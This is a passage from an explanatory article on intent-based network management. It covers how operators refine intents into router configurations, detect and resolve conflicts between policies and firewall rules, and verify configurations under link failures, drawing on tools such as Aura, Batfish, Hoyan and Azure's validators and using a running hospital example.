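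Aura avoids many of these updates by preparing for changes in advance. Meta's data centres are built in regular layers, and all the switches in a layer have the same role, so Aura can describe a huge number of routes with a few "base paths", such as rack switch to fabric switch to rack switch. (Rack switches connect the servers, and fabric switches connect the racks.) It includes enough alternative paths to keep destinations reachable after any two failures. It then loads several policies onto each switch. Route announcements carry labels, and each switch applies the policy that matches the label. To adopt a new policy for some traffic, operators change the label where the announcement starts, and if something goes wrong they change it back.

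The labels also record an announcement's progress along its path, with ten bits identifying the base path and six counting the hops. The count is necessary because a path can pass through the same role twice. In the example above, a rack switch must pass the announcement on at the first hop but stop it at the third, and only the hop count distinguishes the two cases.

Operators write policies in a purpose-built language, RPL, which lets a policy depend on a switch's state. A switch is live, drained (out of service for maintenance) or warm (on its way to being drained). For example, an operator might write a policy to use live switches in preference to warm ones and never use drained ones.

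Ramanathan and colleagues replayed a year of policy changes in a simulation to compare Aura with Propane. With Propane, the median change would have required new configurations on 46.8% of switches. With Aura, the 90th-percentile change would have required them on 2.1%. The gap is partly because Propane was not designed to prepare for later changes. In practice, reviewing a policy took an average of 3.6 days in regions with Aura and 8 days elsewhere, although the sets of policies reviewed were not identical.

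After a major outage, Meta added extra backup paths in all its regions, using Aura in some and making the change by hand in others, which allows a direct comparison. With Aura, the change took four lines of RPL and less than an hour to implement. By hand, it took three experienced engineers 30 days and six rounds of review. Supporting a new network layout had previously taken up to six months, and with Aura one engineer did it in three weeks.

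These gains depend heavily on the regular layout. Ramanathan and colleagues expect any data centre network with similar symmetry to be able to derive its own base paths, but a hospital with three dissimilar sites has little to gain from describing switches by role. Aura also can't divide traffic unequally between paths, which Meta's engineers do when testing new connections. It covers only routing inside data centres, while other teams maintain the rules that block traffic and the services' own policies on network use. Ramanathan and colleagues say that keeping all these consistent is an unsolved problem. At the hospital, Aura could send staff requests through the firewall site, but another system would have to keep guests out.

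### The system model behind it

Every method so far relies on a model of the system. Abduction needs state charts, and Aura needs each switch's role and location. Large companies have built such models as standalone products.

With Robotron, which Facebook's engineers described in 2016, engineers design a network at a high level, and the software generates the device configurations and then monitors the devices. Robotron is built around FBNet, a database that describes the network's devices and how they connect. Ramanathan and colleagues mention that Aura reuses FBNet, so the three-week figure for a new layout doesn't include the time needed to build the database.

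Google's equivalent is MALT, described in 2020, which represents a network at several levels of detail. A program can start from a planned connection between two buildings and find the ports that provide it. Programs for design, configuration, operation and measurement all share the model, so their developers have to agree on what each type of object means. Google's engineers reported learning some painful lessons from maintaining these definitions as the networks changed. This work is ongoing, and faster solvers don't reduce it because it depends on people reaching agreement.

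For a company with hundreds of thousands of switches, a shared model would probably soon save more work than it took to build. The hospital's engineers could write their static route in a minute, but they would need much longer to describe the network formally enough for software to find that route. Their best reason for building a model would be to check a route they had written themselves.

### How refinement goes wrong

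Refinement can be logically correct and still produce a network that the operator doesn't want, sometimes because the model leaves out something that matters. At Meta, an operator wrote a policy to direct traffic to a server but entered an address that belonged to a switch. Aura's checking software tested the configuration on an emulated network and confirmed that the route spread as the policy specified. It didn't check which device the address belonged to, so traffic meant for the switch went to the server. Ramanathan and colleagues planned to add that check, but the engineers learned that they needed it only after traffic had gone to the wrong device.

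Side effects are harder to anticipate, because each setting may be right for the case it was designed for. The hospital's static route works on an ordinary day and when W–F fails, the only failure the staff were asked about. If F–D fails instead, the wards' router still sends requests for records to F, because its own link to F is working. F's best remaining path to the data centre goes back through the wards, at a cost of 6 + 8 = 14, so its router returns the requests to the wards' router, which sends them to F again. Nurses lose access to the records even though the wards' direct link to the data centre still works. The solver met every requirement it was given, but none of them mentioned F–D.

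Meta's rule about drained switches also had a side effect. Keeping traffic off a switch under maintenance is sensible as long as other paths exist, but engineers still need to reach the equipment they are repairing, so the operators had to write an exception for management traffic. The four-line change after the outage also let drained switches carry other traffic as a last resort. The operators had written the original rule with ordinary maintenance in mind and had never wanted those switches to stay idle when the network had no other path.

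Many configurations may satisfy the same specification, including some the operator would reject. The costs x = 8, y = 20 and z = 6 also meet the hospital's two requirements, since 8 < 26 and 6 < 28. Suppose the hospital's Internet connection is at the firewall site. The W–F link costs 20, but a detour through the data centre costs only 8 + 6 = 14, so guests' web traffic passes through the site that holds the patient records. With whole-number costs from 1 to 20, 5,340 combinations meet both requirements, and 1,140 of them, more than a fifth, send guests' traffic through the data centre. A solver could return any of these unless someone adds the requirement y < x + z.

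Choosing between alternative subgoals is an old problem in goal refinement. Van Lamsweerde called it largely open, with only local tactics available, such as preferring the subgoal with fewer serious obstacles. The same problem arises on a single router when rules overlap, so Clarify asks the operator where a new rule should go.

Aura handles part of this by asking the operator about ambiguities instead of guessing. Suppose an operator ranks three of four paths, P1 > P2 > P4, and forgets P3. The compiler could give P3 a default score of 100, but P3 would then tie for first place if the compiler scored the others 100, 50 and 25, and for second if it scored them 200, 100 and 50. Both sets of scores respect the operator's ranking. Similarly, an operator who writes P1 > P2 and P3 > P4 leaves six possible orders. In each case Aura asks for a complete ranking before it generates anything. It also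 asks about hidden conditions, such as when an operator ranks a path first for announcements with a certain label and doesn't mention announcements without it.

These questions take little effort, and they prevent faults that might otherwise appear only during a failure. But they cover only the paths the operator has listed. The hospital never ranked paths for its guests' web traffic, because its request was about patient records and video.

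## Finding and resolving conflicts between goals

The hospital's statements so far have come from one round of questions. In most organisations, several teams add statements over several years, and nobody rereads all the old ones when adding a new one. Suppose that long before anyone planned video consultations, the hospital's security office required all ward traffic to the data centre to cross the firewall. The network team has now added its limit of 10 ms on video delay. The path through the firewall site takes 12 ms, so the hospital can satisfy either statement but not both.

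A program that compared only the two sentences would find no conflict, because one is about firewalls and the other is about delay. To detect one, it would also need to know the delays of the links. Other conflicts can be detected with much less information, and a few require information that nobody has until the network is running.

### Contradictions in the text of the rules

The easiest conflicts to find are between a rule that allows or requires something and a rule that rules it out. Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, describe a policy by its subjects (who acts), its targets (what they act on) and its goals or actions. They argue that two policies with no subjects or targets in common can't conflict. For a direct contradiction, all three sets must overlap:

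S₁ ∩ S₂ ≠ ∅, T₁ ∩ T₂ ≠ ∅ and A₁ ∩ A₂ ≠ ∅

Here S, T and A are the subjects, targets and actions of each policy, and "≠ ∅" means that the two sets share at least one member. *Modality Conflicts*, a slide from Sloman's department at Imperial College, lists three pairs of policies that conflict when this condition holds. For a hospital's backup program, they would be:

- One rule requires it to copy the patient records, and another requires it not to.
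- One rule permits it to copy them, and another forbids it.
- One rule requires it to copy them, and another forbids it.

Software can find all of these without a definition of copying. When one rule requires something that another forbids, Moffett and Sloman consider the conflict less serious, because the outcome isn't in doubt. The access controls will block the copy, though the hospital then has no backup. Permission to copy the records doesn't conflict with an instruction not to copy them, since managers often hold powers that they should not use yet.

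The test depends on knowing who belongs to each group. "Contractors may not open patient records" and "ward nurses may open patient records" are compatible until the hospital hires an agency nurse as a contractor. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, judged that such overlaps often do no harm and that preventing them was neither possible nor desirable. Their analysis tool could ignore an overlap if one policy already took precedence over the other, so people had fewer to resolve.

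Some permissions conflict because of a fact that is in neither rule. For example, permission to enter a payment is logically compatible with permission to sign the cheque for it, but an accountant would object to one supervisor having both. Someone therefore has to declare which pairs of actions the same person must not perform. *Meta-Policies*, another slide from the same department, treats these declarations as policies about policies.

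### Overlapping firewall rules

On a firewall, contradictory rules don't cause a deadlock, because the first rule that matches a packet decides what happens to it. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, compare the sets of packets that rules match, and take the order of the rules into account. They define five anomalies within a single firewall, illustrated here with invented rules for the hospital:

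| Anomaly | Rules, in order | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Deny wards to records; accept nurses to records | The second rule never acts |
| Generalisation | Accept nurses to records; deny wards to records | Nurses are an exception, usually a deliberate one |
| Correlation | Accept nurses to all servers; deny wards to records | Swapping the rules would cut nurses off from the records |
| Redundancy | Accept nurses to all servers; accept nurses to records | Removing the second rule changes nothing |
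| Irrelevance | Accept wards to ward printers | This traffic never crosses the firewall |

The examples of shadowing and generalisation use the same two rules in opposite orders. Al-Shaer and colleagues count shadowing as an error and generalisation only as a warning.

These definitions compare rules two at a time, so they can miss a rule that several others disable together. Suppose a firewall first accepts traffic from the lower half of the wards' addresses, then from the upper half, and then denies all traffic from the wards. The last rule never takes effect, but because it is broader than either of the others, each comparison produces only a warning about generalisation.

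Al-Shaer and colleagues also gave 12 network administrators a set of security requirements and asked them to write the rules. For a single firewall with about 40 rules, anomalies amounted to about 8% of the rules for experts, 13% for intermediates and 27% for beginners. For a network with three firewalls and about 90 rules, the figures were 18%, 26% and 39%. These percentages are not rates of security holes, because many of the anomalies were redundant rules. Al-Shaer and colleagues count redundant rules as errors because they slow filtering, but acknowledge that people sometimes prefer to have them.

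### Conflicts that need a model of the network

In the April 2026 discussion among network operators, Anwar gave an example close to the hospital's. One intent statement required all traffic to cross a firewall, and another required that performance-sensitive services cross no middleboxes. Software could find that conflict by comparing sets, since both statements are about what lies on the path. The hospital's limit of 10 ms specifies a result instead, so the software has to work out which paths would achieve it:

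| Path from wards to data centre | Crosses the firewall | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| W–D | No | 8 ms |
| W–F–D | Yes | 12 ms |

Each statement allows one path, and no path satisfies both. A person can check this in seconds when there are only two paths, but checking can be very hard in large networks. Boutaba and Aib note that most problems of finding a route under several limits at once, such as a maximum delay and a maximum cost, are NP-complete, which in practice means computing time can grow extremely fast as the network grows.

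The hospital's firewall rule and delay limit conflict because the inspected path takes 12 ms and the direct link has no firewall. Changing any one of these four things would remove the conflict. The hospital could restrict the firewall rule to record traffic, raise the video limit to 12 ms, buy faster links to the firewall site, or install a firewall that adds no more than 2 ms on the direct link.

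Restricting the rule takes no extra work, and the static route for the record server already sends the traffic that way. But whether the change is safe depends on why the security office wrote the rule. If the office only wanted to inspect requests for records, the narrower rule is enough. If it wanted to stop an infected ward machine from reaching anything in the data centre, the change would let that machine attack the video server and perhaps reach the records from there. The rule's wording is the same in both cases, so someone who knows the reason for it has to approve the change.

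*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) observes that people often state an intent without saying whether a waypoint (a place the traffic should pass through) is "preferred" or "mandatory". Saying so would have helped here, because video can take the direct link if the firewall is preferred, but the hospital has to change something else if it is mandatory.

### Conflicts that appear only in operation

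Moffett and Sloman describe a computer that one manager must take out of service for maintenance and another must keep in service for scheduled jobs. The two duties conflict only if they fall at the same time. The hospital's capacity needs for video and records likewise conflict only when the direct link fails. Engineers can find some of these conflicts in advance by analysing failures, but they can't predict every combination of failures and demand.

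*A Standardized Ontology for Intent-Based Security Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) considers conflicts inevitable when separate administrative domains state intents for the same infrastructure. In its example, a business team wants the highest possible throughput and a security team wants to throttle requests. If the throttling starts only during an attack, the two teams may not notice the conflict for years.

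Software may never detect a conflict between systems that represent the same object separately. If the maintenance system and the scheduling system in Moffett and Sloman's example keep separate records of the same computer, nothing in either system shows that the two records refer to one machine. Moffett and Sloman conclude that designers have to prevent this by making sure no real object has two representations.

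### What each way of resolving a conflict discards

Clemm and colleagues object that software can't settle conflicts between policy rules without knowing what the rules are for. This objection also applies to many intent statements. "Video delay at most 10 ms" is a goal rather than a rule, but it leaves out why the limit is 10 ms instead of 12 and what the hospital would give up to meet it.

Most automatic methods fill that gap with a general principle. The table applies the common ones to the hospital's conflict.

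| Method | Result for video | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, with security first | 12 ms, inspected | The delay limit, however small the change that would have saved it |
| The more specific statement wins | 8 ms, uninspected | The security office's claim that its rule has no exceptions |
| Prohibitions win | 12 ms, inspected | Any exception that allows something |
| Composition of separate policies | 12 ms, inspected, if the policies can't express delay | Requirements that the common format leaves out |
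| Negotiation | Depends on what each side can offer | Concerns that neither side raises |
| Asking a person | Depends on the person | Time, and often the reason for the decision |

Fixed priorities work well for access control. Moffett and Sloman describe a scheme with three levels. Everything is forbidden by default, explicit permissions override the default, and mandatory prohibitions override the permissions. Two permissions can't contradict each other, so every question of access has an answer. Clemm and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for intent, in which security is at a deeper level that overrides the others and that ordinary operations can't modify. Priorities are less reliable if several teams assign them, because each team may rank its own statements highest.

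Letting the more specific statement win gives the hospital the result it probably wants, but only because the video limit happens to cover less traffic than the firewall rule. The method can't resolve conflicts between correlated rules, where neither is more specific. It also makes access hard to withdraw. If a nurse has permission to read the record server and the hospital later bars that nurse from all servers, the old permission is more specific and still applies. *Precedence*, also from Imperial College, gives revoking access as the reason for letting prohibitions win, although it says the specific-first principle may be more intuitive in many situations. If prohibitions win, however, the hospital can't ban everyone from the records and then add an exception for nurses. It has to exclude nurses when it writes the ban.

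Composition is meant to keep every statement. In *PGA*, each team draws a graph of which groups may communicate and which middleboxes their traffic must cross, and software merges the graphs. This suits teams that don't know about each other's policies. But the original graphs can't express delay, so the software would send video through the firewall without reporting a conflict. Janus, a later system based on the same graphs, adds quality-of-service requirements and satisfies as many policies as it can. The hospital has one policy on each side, so counting policies wouldn't determine which to follow.

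Negotiation can find solutions that the original statements exclude. For example, the security office might accept uninspected video for six months if the hospital then pays for a second firewall. Splitting the difference between 10 ms and 12 ms would not help, because an 11 ms limit still rules out the 12 ms path. To negotiate, software needs information about what each side would accept in exchange for what, which could come from a utility function. *An Agentic Framework for Intent Co-Creation in 6G NaaS* (2026) finds that current intent models have limited ability to negotiate between service quality, cost and available resources.

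Large telephone companies are still working on how to handle conflicts between intents. TM Forum's *Conflict management in intent-based networks*, a 2026 demonstration project whose members include T-Mobile USA, Vodafone and Telstra, uses fixed rules and AI to propose resolutions or carry them out. Research systems vary widely in how much they check for conflicts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of software that makes decisions in network control loops, lists one system with only a basic check against earlier intents, and another that learns to set the priorities of several services together, using a model of how they compete for resources.

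Al-Shaer and colleagues' tool warns the administrator about an anomaly between firewalls but makes the change if the administrator confirms it, because there may be a good reason for it, such as a temporary block or a live test. But a person needs a good explanation of the conflict to decide well, and *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (2026) notes that existing tools often give little guidance on why a conflict occurs or how to resolve it. For the hospital, a useful warning would list the two statements, the two facts and the four possible changes. It should go to someone with authority over both teams, since the network team can't waive a security rule even if it understands the problem.

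### Statements that look redundant

Anwar's message to the operators' list also claimed that over 95% of the intent statements in one large production dataset were redundant because broader, older ones already covered them. In Anwar's example, a network that meets a 20 ms delay limit for all services also meets a separate 25 ms limit for voice calls. Anwar added that the dataset often didn't record how people had resolved conflicts, and assumed that they had relied on unstated priorities or later clarifications.

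The 95% figure comes from a single unpublished dataset, which Anwar attributed first to a service provider and later to an enterprise network. Anwar planned to publish the results when the project was complete. Several engineers on the list doubted the figure, at least for firewall rules or routing policies, but Anwar was counting higher-level requirements, which may well overlap more.

Herrin asked how Anwar knew that the redundancy was unintentional. A dataset shows a network at only one or a few moments, and different rules begin to matter when something breaks. Others on the list pointed out that people can change or waive the broad statement. If the hospital relaxed a general limit from 20 ms to 40 ms, a separate 25 ms limit would still protect voice calls, unless someone had deleted it as redundant. Ronan thought such duplication was very intentional, because the team responsible for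 voice states what voice needs without regard to other teams' requirements.

In the hospital, suppose the firewall blocks guests from the record server, and the wards' router also drops their traffic to it. While W–F works, all requests for records go through the firewall site, so the router's rule doesn't affect who can reach them. An engineer tidying up the configuration might reasonably delete the rule. The next time W–F failed, requests would take the direct link so that nurses could still work, and guests could reach the records too.

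## Checking a configuration before it runs

Before an engineer deletes the router's rule against guests, a program can analyse the new configuration with W–F down and find that guests would reach the records. Engineers call this verification. Unlike a test, which tries only some cases, verification establishes whether a configuration has a formal property in every case the system model covers.

### Checking many packets at once

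Verification is hard for most software because a program's next step can depend on everything it has done before. A router is simpler. It decides what to do with a packet from the header and the port where the packet arrived, and it treats identical headers alike until its tables change. Forwarding is therefore a function in the mathematical sense, and software can apply it to a large set of headers in one step. (Some firewalls also remember earlier packets, which takes extra work to model.)

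Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, treat a header as a string of bits and ignore what the bits mean. An x in the string stands for either value, so 1x10 is the set containing 1010 and 1110. Each device has a transfer function:

T(h, p) = {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

Each device is modelled as a function that takes a header h arriving at port p and returns the headers and ports that come out. If nothing comes out, the device has dropped the packet. Applying the functions of the devices along a path in turn gives the behaviour of the whole path.

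Suppose the hospital used 4-bit headers. The first bit is 1 for staff and 0 for guests, the second separates web traffic from everything else, and the last two give the destination, with 10 for the record server. To find out what the wards can send to the records, software starts with xxxx, which is all 16 headers:

1. The wards' router looks up the record server, and xx10 matches.
2. Its rule against guests removes 0x10. To subtract a set, the software intersects with everything outside it: xx10 ∩ (1xxx ∪ xx0x ∪ xxx1). Two strings share no headers if one has a 0 where the other has a 1, so only 1x10 is left.
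3. The router sends 1x10 to the firewall. If the firewall accepts it all, 1x10 arrives at the record server.

Every header in 1x10 begins with 1, so no guest's packet can arrive. The software establishes this for all 16 headers without testing each one. Testing each one would be infeasible for a basic Internet header, which has 160 bits and more than 10⁴⁸ possible values. Rules can split a set into many pieces, but Kazemian and colleagues argue that the number usually stays manageable because rules near the core of a network tend to be broad.

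### Writing the properties formally

To state a property, engineers need a notation for where traffic goes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* uses a compact one. Path(s, c) is the path that traffic of class c takes from s, found by following each device's next hop until the traffic arrives, gets dropped or enters a loop. With s as the source, t as the destination and w as a device on the way, the usual properties are:

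| Property | Formal statement | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Path(s, c) ends at t | Nurses' requests reach the record server |
| Isolation | Path(s, c) does not end at t | Guests' packets never reach it |
| Waypointing | If Path(s, c) ends at t, it contains w | Record traffic crosses F |
| No loops | Path(s, c) is finite | No request circulates between W and F |
| Limited delay | The link delays on Path(s, c) add up to at most 10 ms | Video consultations work |

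Because the waypointing property is conditional, a configuration that drops every request for a record satisfies it, much as an empty list passed the check in Lahiri's example. The hospital therefore also has to check reachability.

Each statement also has to specify which sources and classes it covers, and ordinary sentences often don't. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts", which has at least four meanings. It could mean that every machine in A must reach every machine in B, or only that at least one machine in A must reach at least one in B. Under the weaker reading, "the wards should reach the data centre" holds as long as one laptop can reach one server. Batfish originally took properties as logical formulas, but its developers found it impractical to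 ask network engineers to write them, so they replaced the formulas with narrower queries that engineers fill in with sources, destinations and kinds of packet.

### Loops at Stanford

Header space analysis can search for loops without a user specifying where to look. Software starts with every possible header at one port and follows the set through the network. If part of the set comes back to the same port, there is a loop. The software then works backwards to find which of the original headers produced the ones that came back. If all the returning headers are among those originals, the packets will circulate forever. If none are, the packets won't go round the same loop again. If only some are, the software repeats the comparison.

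Kazemian and colleagues tried this on Stanford University's backbone network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries. The search took under ten minutes for 30 ports on a laptop, after about two and a half minutes of preparation. It found endless loops for packets to 10 addresses, although in practice routers eventually discard looping packets because each packet carries a counter that runs out. Stanford had divided its network into virtual networks, each running a protocol that prevents loops inside it, but nothing prevented a packet from leaving one virtual network for another and coming back.

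The switches normally avoided these loops because they had learned where particular machines were. Kazemian and colleagues left this information out of the model because it expires. A test with live traffic would probably have missed the fault.

### From forwarding tables to proposed configurations

Stanford's tables came from routers already in service, so the check could find only faults that the network already had. Batfish instead starts from configuration files that engineers haven't installed yet. It works in four stages:

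1. It translates each vendor's files into a common format.
2. It simulates the routing protocols, given which links are up and what neighbouring networks announce, and derives the forwarding tables.
3. It checks a property against those tables, using sets of packets. For waypointing, it adds one extra bit to each header and sets the bit when a packet crosses the firewall. Any packet that arrives without the bit has bypassed it.
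4. If the property fails, it produces an example packet and shows how the network would handle it.

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the original Batfish paper, describes using the tool on two large university networks, where it found many violations of three properties. The operators confirmed that most were configuration errors and fixed several within a day of hearing about them. By 2023, according to Brown and colleagues, Batfish could analyse networks of thousands of devices in minutes.

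### The hospital with each link down

Each run of such a simulation covers one combination of working and broken links. For the hospital, four runs cover the case where every link works and the failure of each link. The runs use the earlier configuration, with delays as link costs and a static route on the wards' router that sends record traffic to F.

| Link down | Record traffic | Video | What fails |
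|---|---|---|---|
| None | W–F–D, 12 ms | W–D, 8 ms | Nothing |
| W–D | W–F–D, 12 ms | W–F–D, 12 ms | Video exceeds 10 ms |
| W–F | W–D, 8 ms | W–D, 8 ms | Record traffic skips F |
| F–D | Loops between W and F | W–D, 8 ms | Records are unreachable |

This configuration would pass a check that covered only normal operation, yet the failure of any one link breaks something. With F–D down, the waypointing property would still pass, because no requests arrive at all and so none arrive without crossing F.

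The three failures need different responses. The hospital has already agreed that nurses may skip the firewall when W–F is down, but a verifier will keep reporting a failure until somebody writes that exception into the property. Somebody still has to decide whether a consultation may run at 12 ms. The loop is a mistake and needs to be fixed.

Engineers could remove the loop and keep inspection by steering record traffic to the firewall and back. With F–D down, requests would go W–F–W–D and take 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 ms. With W–F down, they would go W–D–F–D, which also takes 20 ms. The records have no delay limit, so both paths are acceptable. The hospital's staff had been asked to choose between uninspected access and no access when W–F fails, but slower, inspected access was also possible. With steering, they would face that choice only when both of the firewall site's links are down and the direct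 link still works.

For this to work, a router must account for where a packet came from. The wards' router must send a request to F when it arrives from a ward, but to D when it comes back from F. The function T(h, p) can express this because it includes the port. The simpler Path notation can't, since it gives a device the same next hop for a class of traffic on every visit. Kazemian and colleagues also define a loop as a return to the same port, not the same device. A checker that tracked only devices would report W–F–W–D as a loop and reject a configuration that works.

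### Covering combinations of failures

Simulating each combination of link failures separately soon becomes impractical, because a network with 1,000 links has about 167 million combinations of up to three failures. Minesweeper, a verifier from 2017, instead describes the whole network's behaviour in one logical formula, with a variable for each link that is true when the link is up. A solver then searches for any combination of failures that violates the property being checked. But *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Minesweeper couldn't finish within 24 hours on less than a tenth of Alibaba's wide-area network, which connects the company's data centres.

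Alibaba's own verifier, Hoyan, combines the two approaches. It simulates the network once and attaches to each route a short formula for the links that the route needs. At the hospital, let a, b and c mean that W–D, W–F and F–D are up. With the static route in place, the formulas are:

- Requests for records arrive: (b ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ a)
- They arrive by way of F: b ∧ c
- Video meets its limit: a

The first formula is true if both of the firewall site's links are up, or if W–F is down (¬b) and the direct link is up. Together the three formulas cover all eight combinations of links being up or down. A solver can then find the fewest failures that make a formula false. For the arrival of requests, that number is one, because losing F–D alone makes the formula false.

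Hoyan also discards any route that needs more failures than the operator wants to consider. When Ye and colleagues allowed for three failures, this and other pruning left only 2% of the conditions on average. Checking routes across the whole network, which then had hundreds of routers, took about 8 minutes with no failures and just under 3 hours with up to three.

Under BGP, the outcome can depend on which of two announcements reaches a router first, as well as on failures. Ye and colleagues describe a planned change at Alibaba that would have sent traffic to the intended exit if the announcements arrived in one order, and to a different exit if they arrived in the other. Hoyan can treat the order as a set of variables too, and report when a configuration has more than one possible outcome.

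*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out that the properties should also hold in the intermediate states a change passes through while engineers install it. Suppose the hospital's F–D link originally had a cost of 20, and the engineers plan to lower it to 6 and add the static route. The final configuration is fine on an ordinary day. But if they add the static route first, F's lowest-cost path to the data centre goes back through the wards, at a cost of 14, and requests for records loop until someone lowers the link's cost. Lowering the cost before adding the route avoids this.

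### Verification at Microsoft

Microsoft has used verification in its Azure cloud since 2013. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes two tools, one for access control lists and one for forwarding tables. Both check each router separately against a "local contract", a set of requirements that software derives from the data centre's architecture, so neither needs a snapshot of the whole network.

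Local checks can establish a global property because the architecture is regular. If every router sends packets for a given address to a router one layer closer to that address, the packets can't loop and must eventually arrive. Checking one router doesn't require another router's table, so many checks can run in parallel. Microsoft reported checking hundreds of thousands of routers, with trillions of paths between them, in minutes. The checks found configuration errors, software bugs, faulty hardware, and mistakes that engineers had made while fixing something else.

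Many such faults have no visible effect at first. Bjørner and Jayaraman (2016) note in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* that a broken contract may be discovered only when someone attacks the network or a correctly configured device goes offline.

Local checks don't work for every property. Whether a data centre still has a spare path depends on all its devices together, so a check that considers each device's removal separately can approve every removal and miss their combined effect. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's review of an outage in which a safety check failed in this way.

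Researchers are also developing local methods for less regular networks. *CB-VER* (2026) checks properties such as reachability and whether hijacked routes are blocked on artificial data-centre networks of up to 2,000 devices. It also checks reachability on a real configuration from Internet2, which has only 10 internal routers but 283 external neighbours. Alibaba's engineers considered an earlier method of this type and found it hard to use, partly because someone would have had to write the local requirements. Microsoft could derive these requirements from its architecture, but Alibaba's wide-area network is not as regular.

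### Verification at Alibaba

Hoyan has been in use since 2018, and its developers have published some of the errors it caught. In one case, engineers planned to raise the preference value for static routes from 1 to 150 on hundreds of routers. A lower value means a stronger preference. Two old routers had BGP routes set to 30 for a specific business reason, so the change would have made them choose BGP routes over their static routes. An engineer reading the plan would have had little reason to look for two exceptions among hundreds of routers.

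*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network now has more than 2,000 routers and that Hoyan checks routes for millions of prefixes and the paths of billions of traffic flows, usually within minutes. In 2024, about 72% of the risks it found came from wrong commands or flaws in the design of a change. Another 16% came from existing errors that the change would have activated. For example, engineers had installed a policy on two routers in advance but left part of it out on one of them. The omission had no effect at the time, but Hoyan found that a later change relied on the missing part and would have overloaded a link.

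Yuan and colleagues report that misconfiguration once caused 56% of the network's incidents and now causes 5%. These are shares of all incidents, so an increase in other kinds would also have lowered the figure. The 2020 paper gives stronger evidence, because it reports that the rate of incidents triggered by updates fell by more than half in Hoyan's second year. Neither paper has a comparison network without Hoyan, but the individual cases make it hard to doubt that the system prevented some outages. The remaining 5% of incidents involve settings outside Hoyan's scope, such as maximum packet size.

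### When the model differs from the equipment

A proof about a model applies to the network only if the devices behave as the model predicts. When Alibaba first compared Hoyan's predictions with its working routers, the accuracy was below 60% for 79% of the prefixes, mainly because vendors interpret the same instruction differently. For example, when told to remove private network numbers from a route's path, some routers remove all of them, while others stop at the first number that isn't private.

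Defaults caused even more trouble. Vendors disagree about what a device should do with a packet that matches none of its rules, and Ye and colleagues estimate that this could affect 87.5% of Alibaba's devices. If the hospital's firewall had a rule accepting nurses' traffic to the records and no rule about anyone else's, guests would be locked out on one vendor's firewall but could read patient records on another's. A verifier that modeled the wrong default would get the wrong result about guests' access.

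Brown and colleagues found much the same with Batfish. Most errors in its model came from situations that no manual describes, such as a router whose configuration refers to a policy that doesn't exist. Batfish's developers rarely traced errors to differences between versions of a vendor's software, though that is a common explanation. They now have network engineers build small test networks that include these undocumented situations, run the vendors' real software on them, and compare the results with Batfish's model every day. These tests cover only the situations that someone thinks to include.

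Each day Alibaba compares the current routes and traffic that Hoyan predicts with what its monitoring systems report. The cause of a difference can be hard to find, because a router may silently drop a label from a route and the effect may appear only two routers further on. Once engineers find the cause, they can usually correct the model with a few dozen lines of code. Accuracy was close to 100% by 2020, but the work continued, and Yuan and colleagues list 16 further differences between vendors.

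Those differences are no longer the largest source of error. Over six months in 2022 and 2023, they accounted for about 6% of the problems that Yuan and colleagues identified. More than half came from the monitoring data that Hoyan takes as input, such as missing routes or an outdated map of the network. So a verifier can model every device correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion if its input data is wrong about which links exist.

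Another approach is to run the vendors' own software on virtual machines. *Microsoft Runs a Simulation of the Entire Azure Network to Prevent Outages* (Branscombe, 2017) describes CrystalNet, which Microsoft built because it could not duplicate its whole network for testing. Running the real software reproduces each vendor's quirks, including bugs. But Ye and colleagues found that not every vendor would supply software that runs on virtual machines, and they put the cost of emulating a single data centre at about $100 an hour. An emulated network also runs only one sequence of events at a time, so it doesn't replace a check of every possible failure.

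Some useful checks hardly depend on a model of routing. Users of Batfish often want to know whether two devices have the same address, or whether a configuration mentions an undefined policy. These checks also point directly to the faulty line. *Concord* (Beckett, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns such checks from example configurations. Like a mined specification, a learned check reflects what engineers usually did, including any mistake they usually made.

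The 8 ms delay modelled for the hospital's video leaves out time spent in queues, so the proof that video stays within the 10 ms limit doesn't hold at busy times.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

Even a perfect model can't show that a requirement is missing. Alibaba's engineers wanted to move traffic for a list of destinations from one Internet provider to another. Hoyan confirmed that the listed traffic would move, but it also showed that links to the new provider would be overloaded. The engineers then added a requirement that all other routes stay the same, and the configuration failed it. Someone had used the command for IPv4 addresses instead of the one for IPv6, so the router would have ignored the list and moved all the traffic.

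In another case nobody added that requirement. The engineer had correctly described what should change, and Hoyan verified it, but the change also altered other routes and the engineers had to reverse it. Alibaba's tools now add "others do not change" by default. In formal terms, for every route r outside the intended change:

next hop of r before = next hop of r after

This default could also have caught the link costs that sent the hospital guests' web traffic through the data centre. If that traffic previously went straight to the firewall site, comparing the two configurations would have shown the change in route. The default can't help with a new network, which has no earlier state, and it preserves existing mistakes. If guests can already reach the records, "others do not change" requires the new configuration to keep allowing it.

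Writing more properties can also produce more harmless violations, because a verifier considers every possible packet. Brown and colleagues give the example of requiring that one machine can reach a service. Batfish may report a violation because the network correctly drops packets with a forged source address. An engineer could list such exceptions, but many of them arise from defaults or from parts of the network that the engineer doesn't manage. The engineer can easily miss a real violation in a long list of harmless ones.

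Coverage measures show engineers which parts of a configuration their checks have examined. NetCov, a tool presented in 2023, traces each forwarding entry that a test uses back to the configuration lines that produced it, even when those lines are on another device. An existing set of tests for Internet2 covered only 26% of the configuration lines. Three new tests, written with the tool's help, covered another 17%.

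A test can cover a line without depending on it. The test that guests can't reach the records covers the rule against guests on the wards' router, but it would pass without that rule unless W–F was down. A stricter measure than coverage would be to delete each line from the model in turn and see whether any check fails, with every link working and with each link down.

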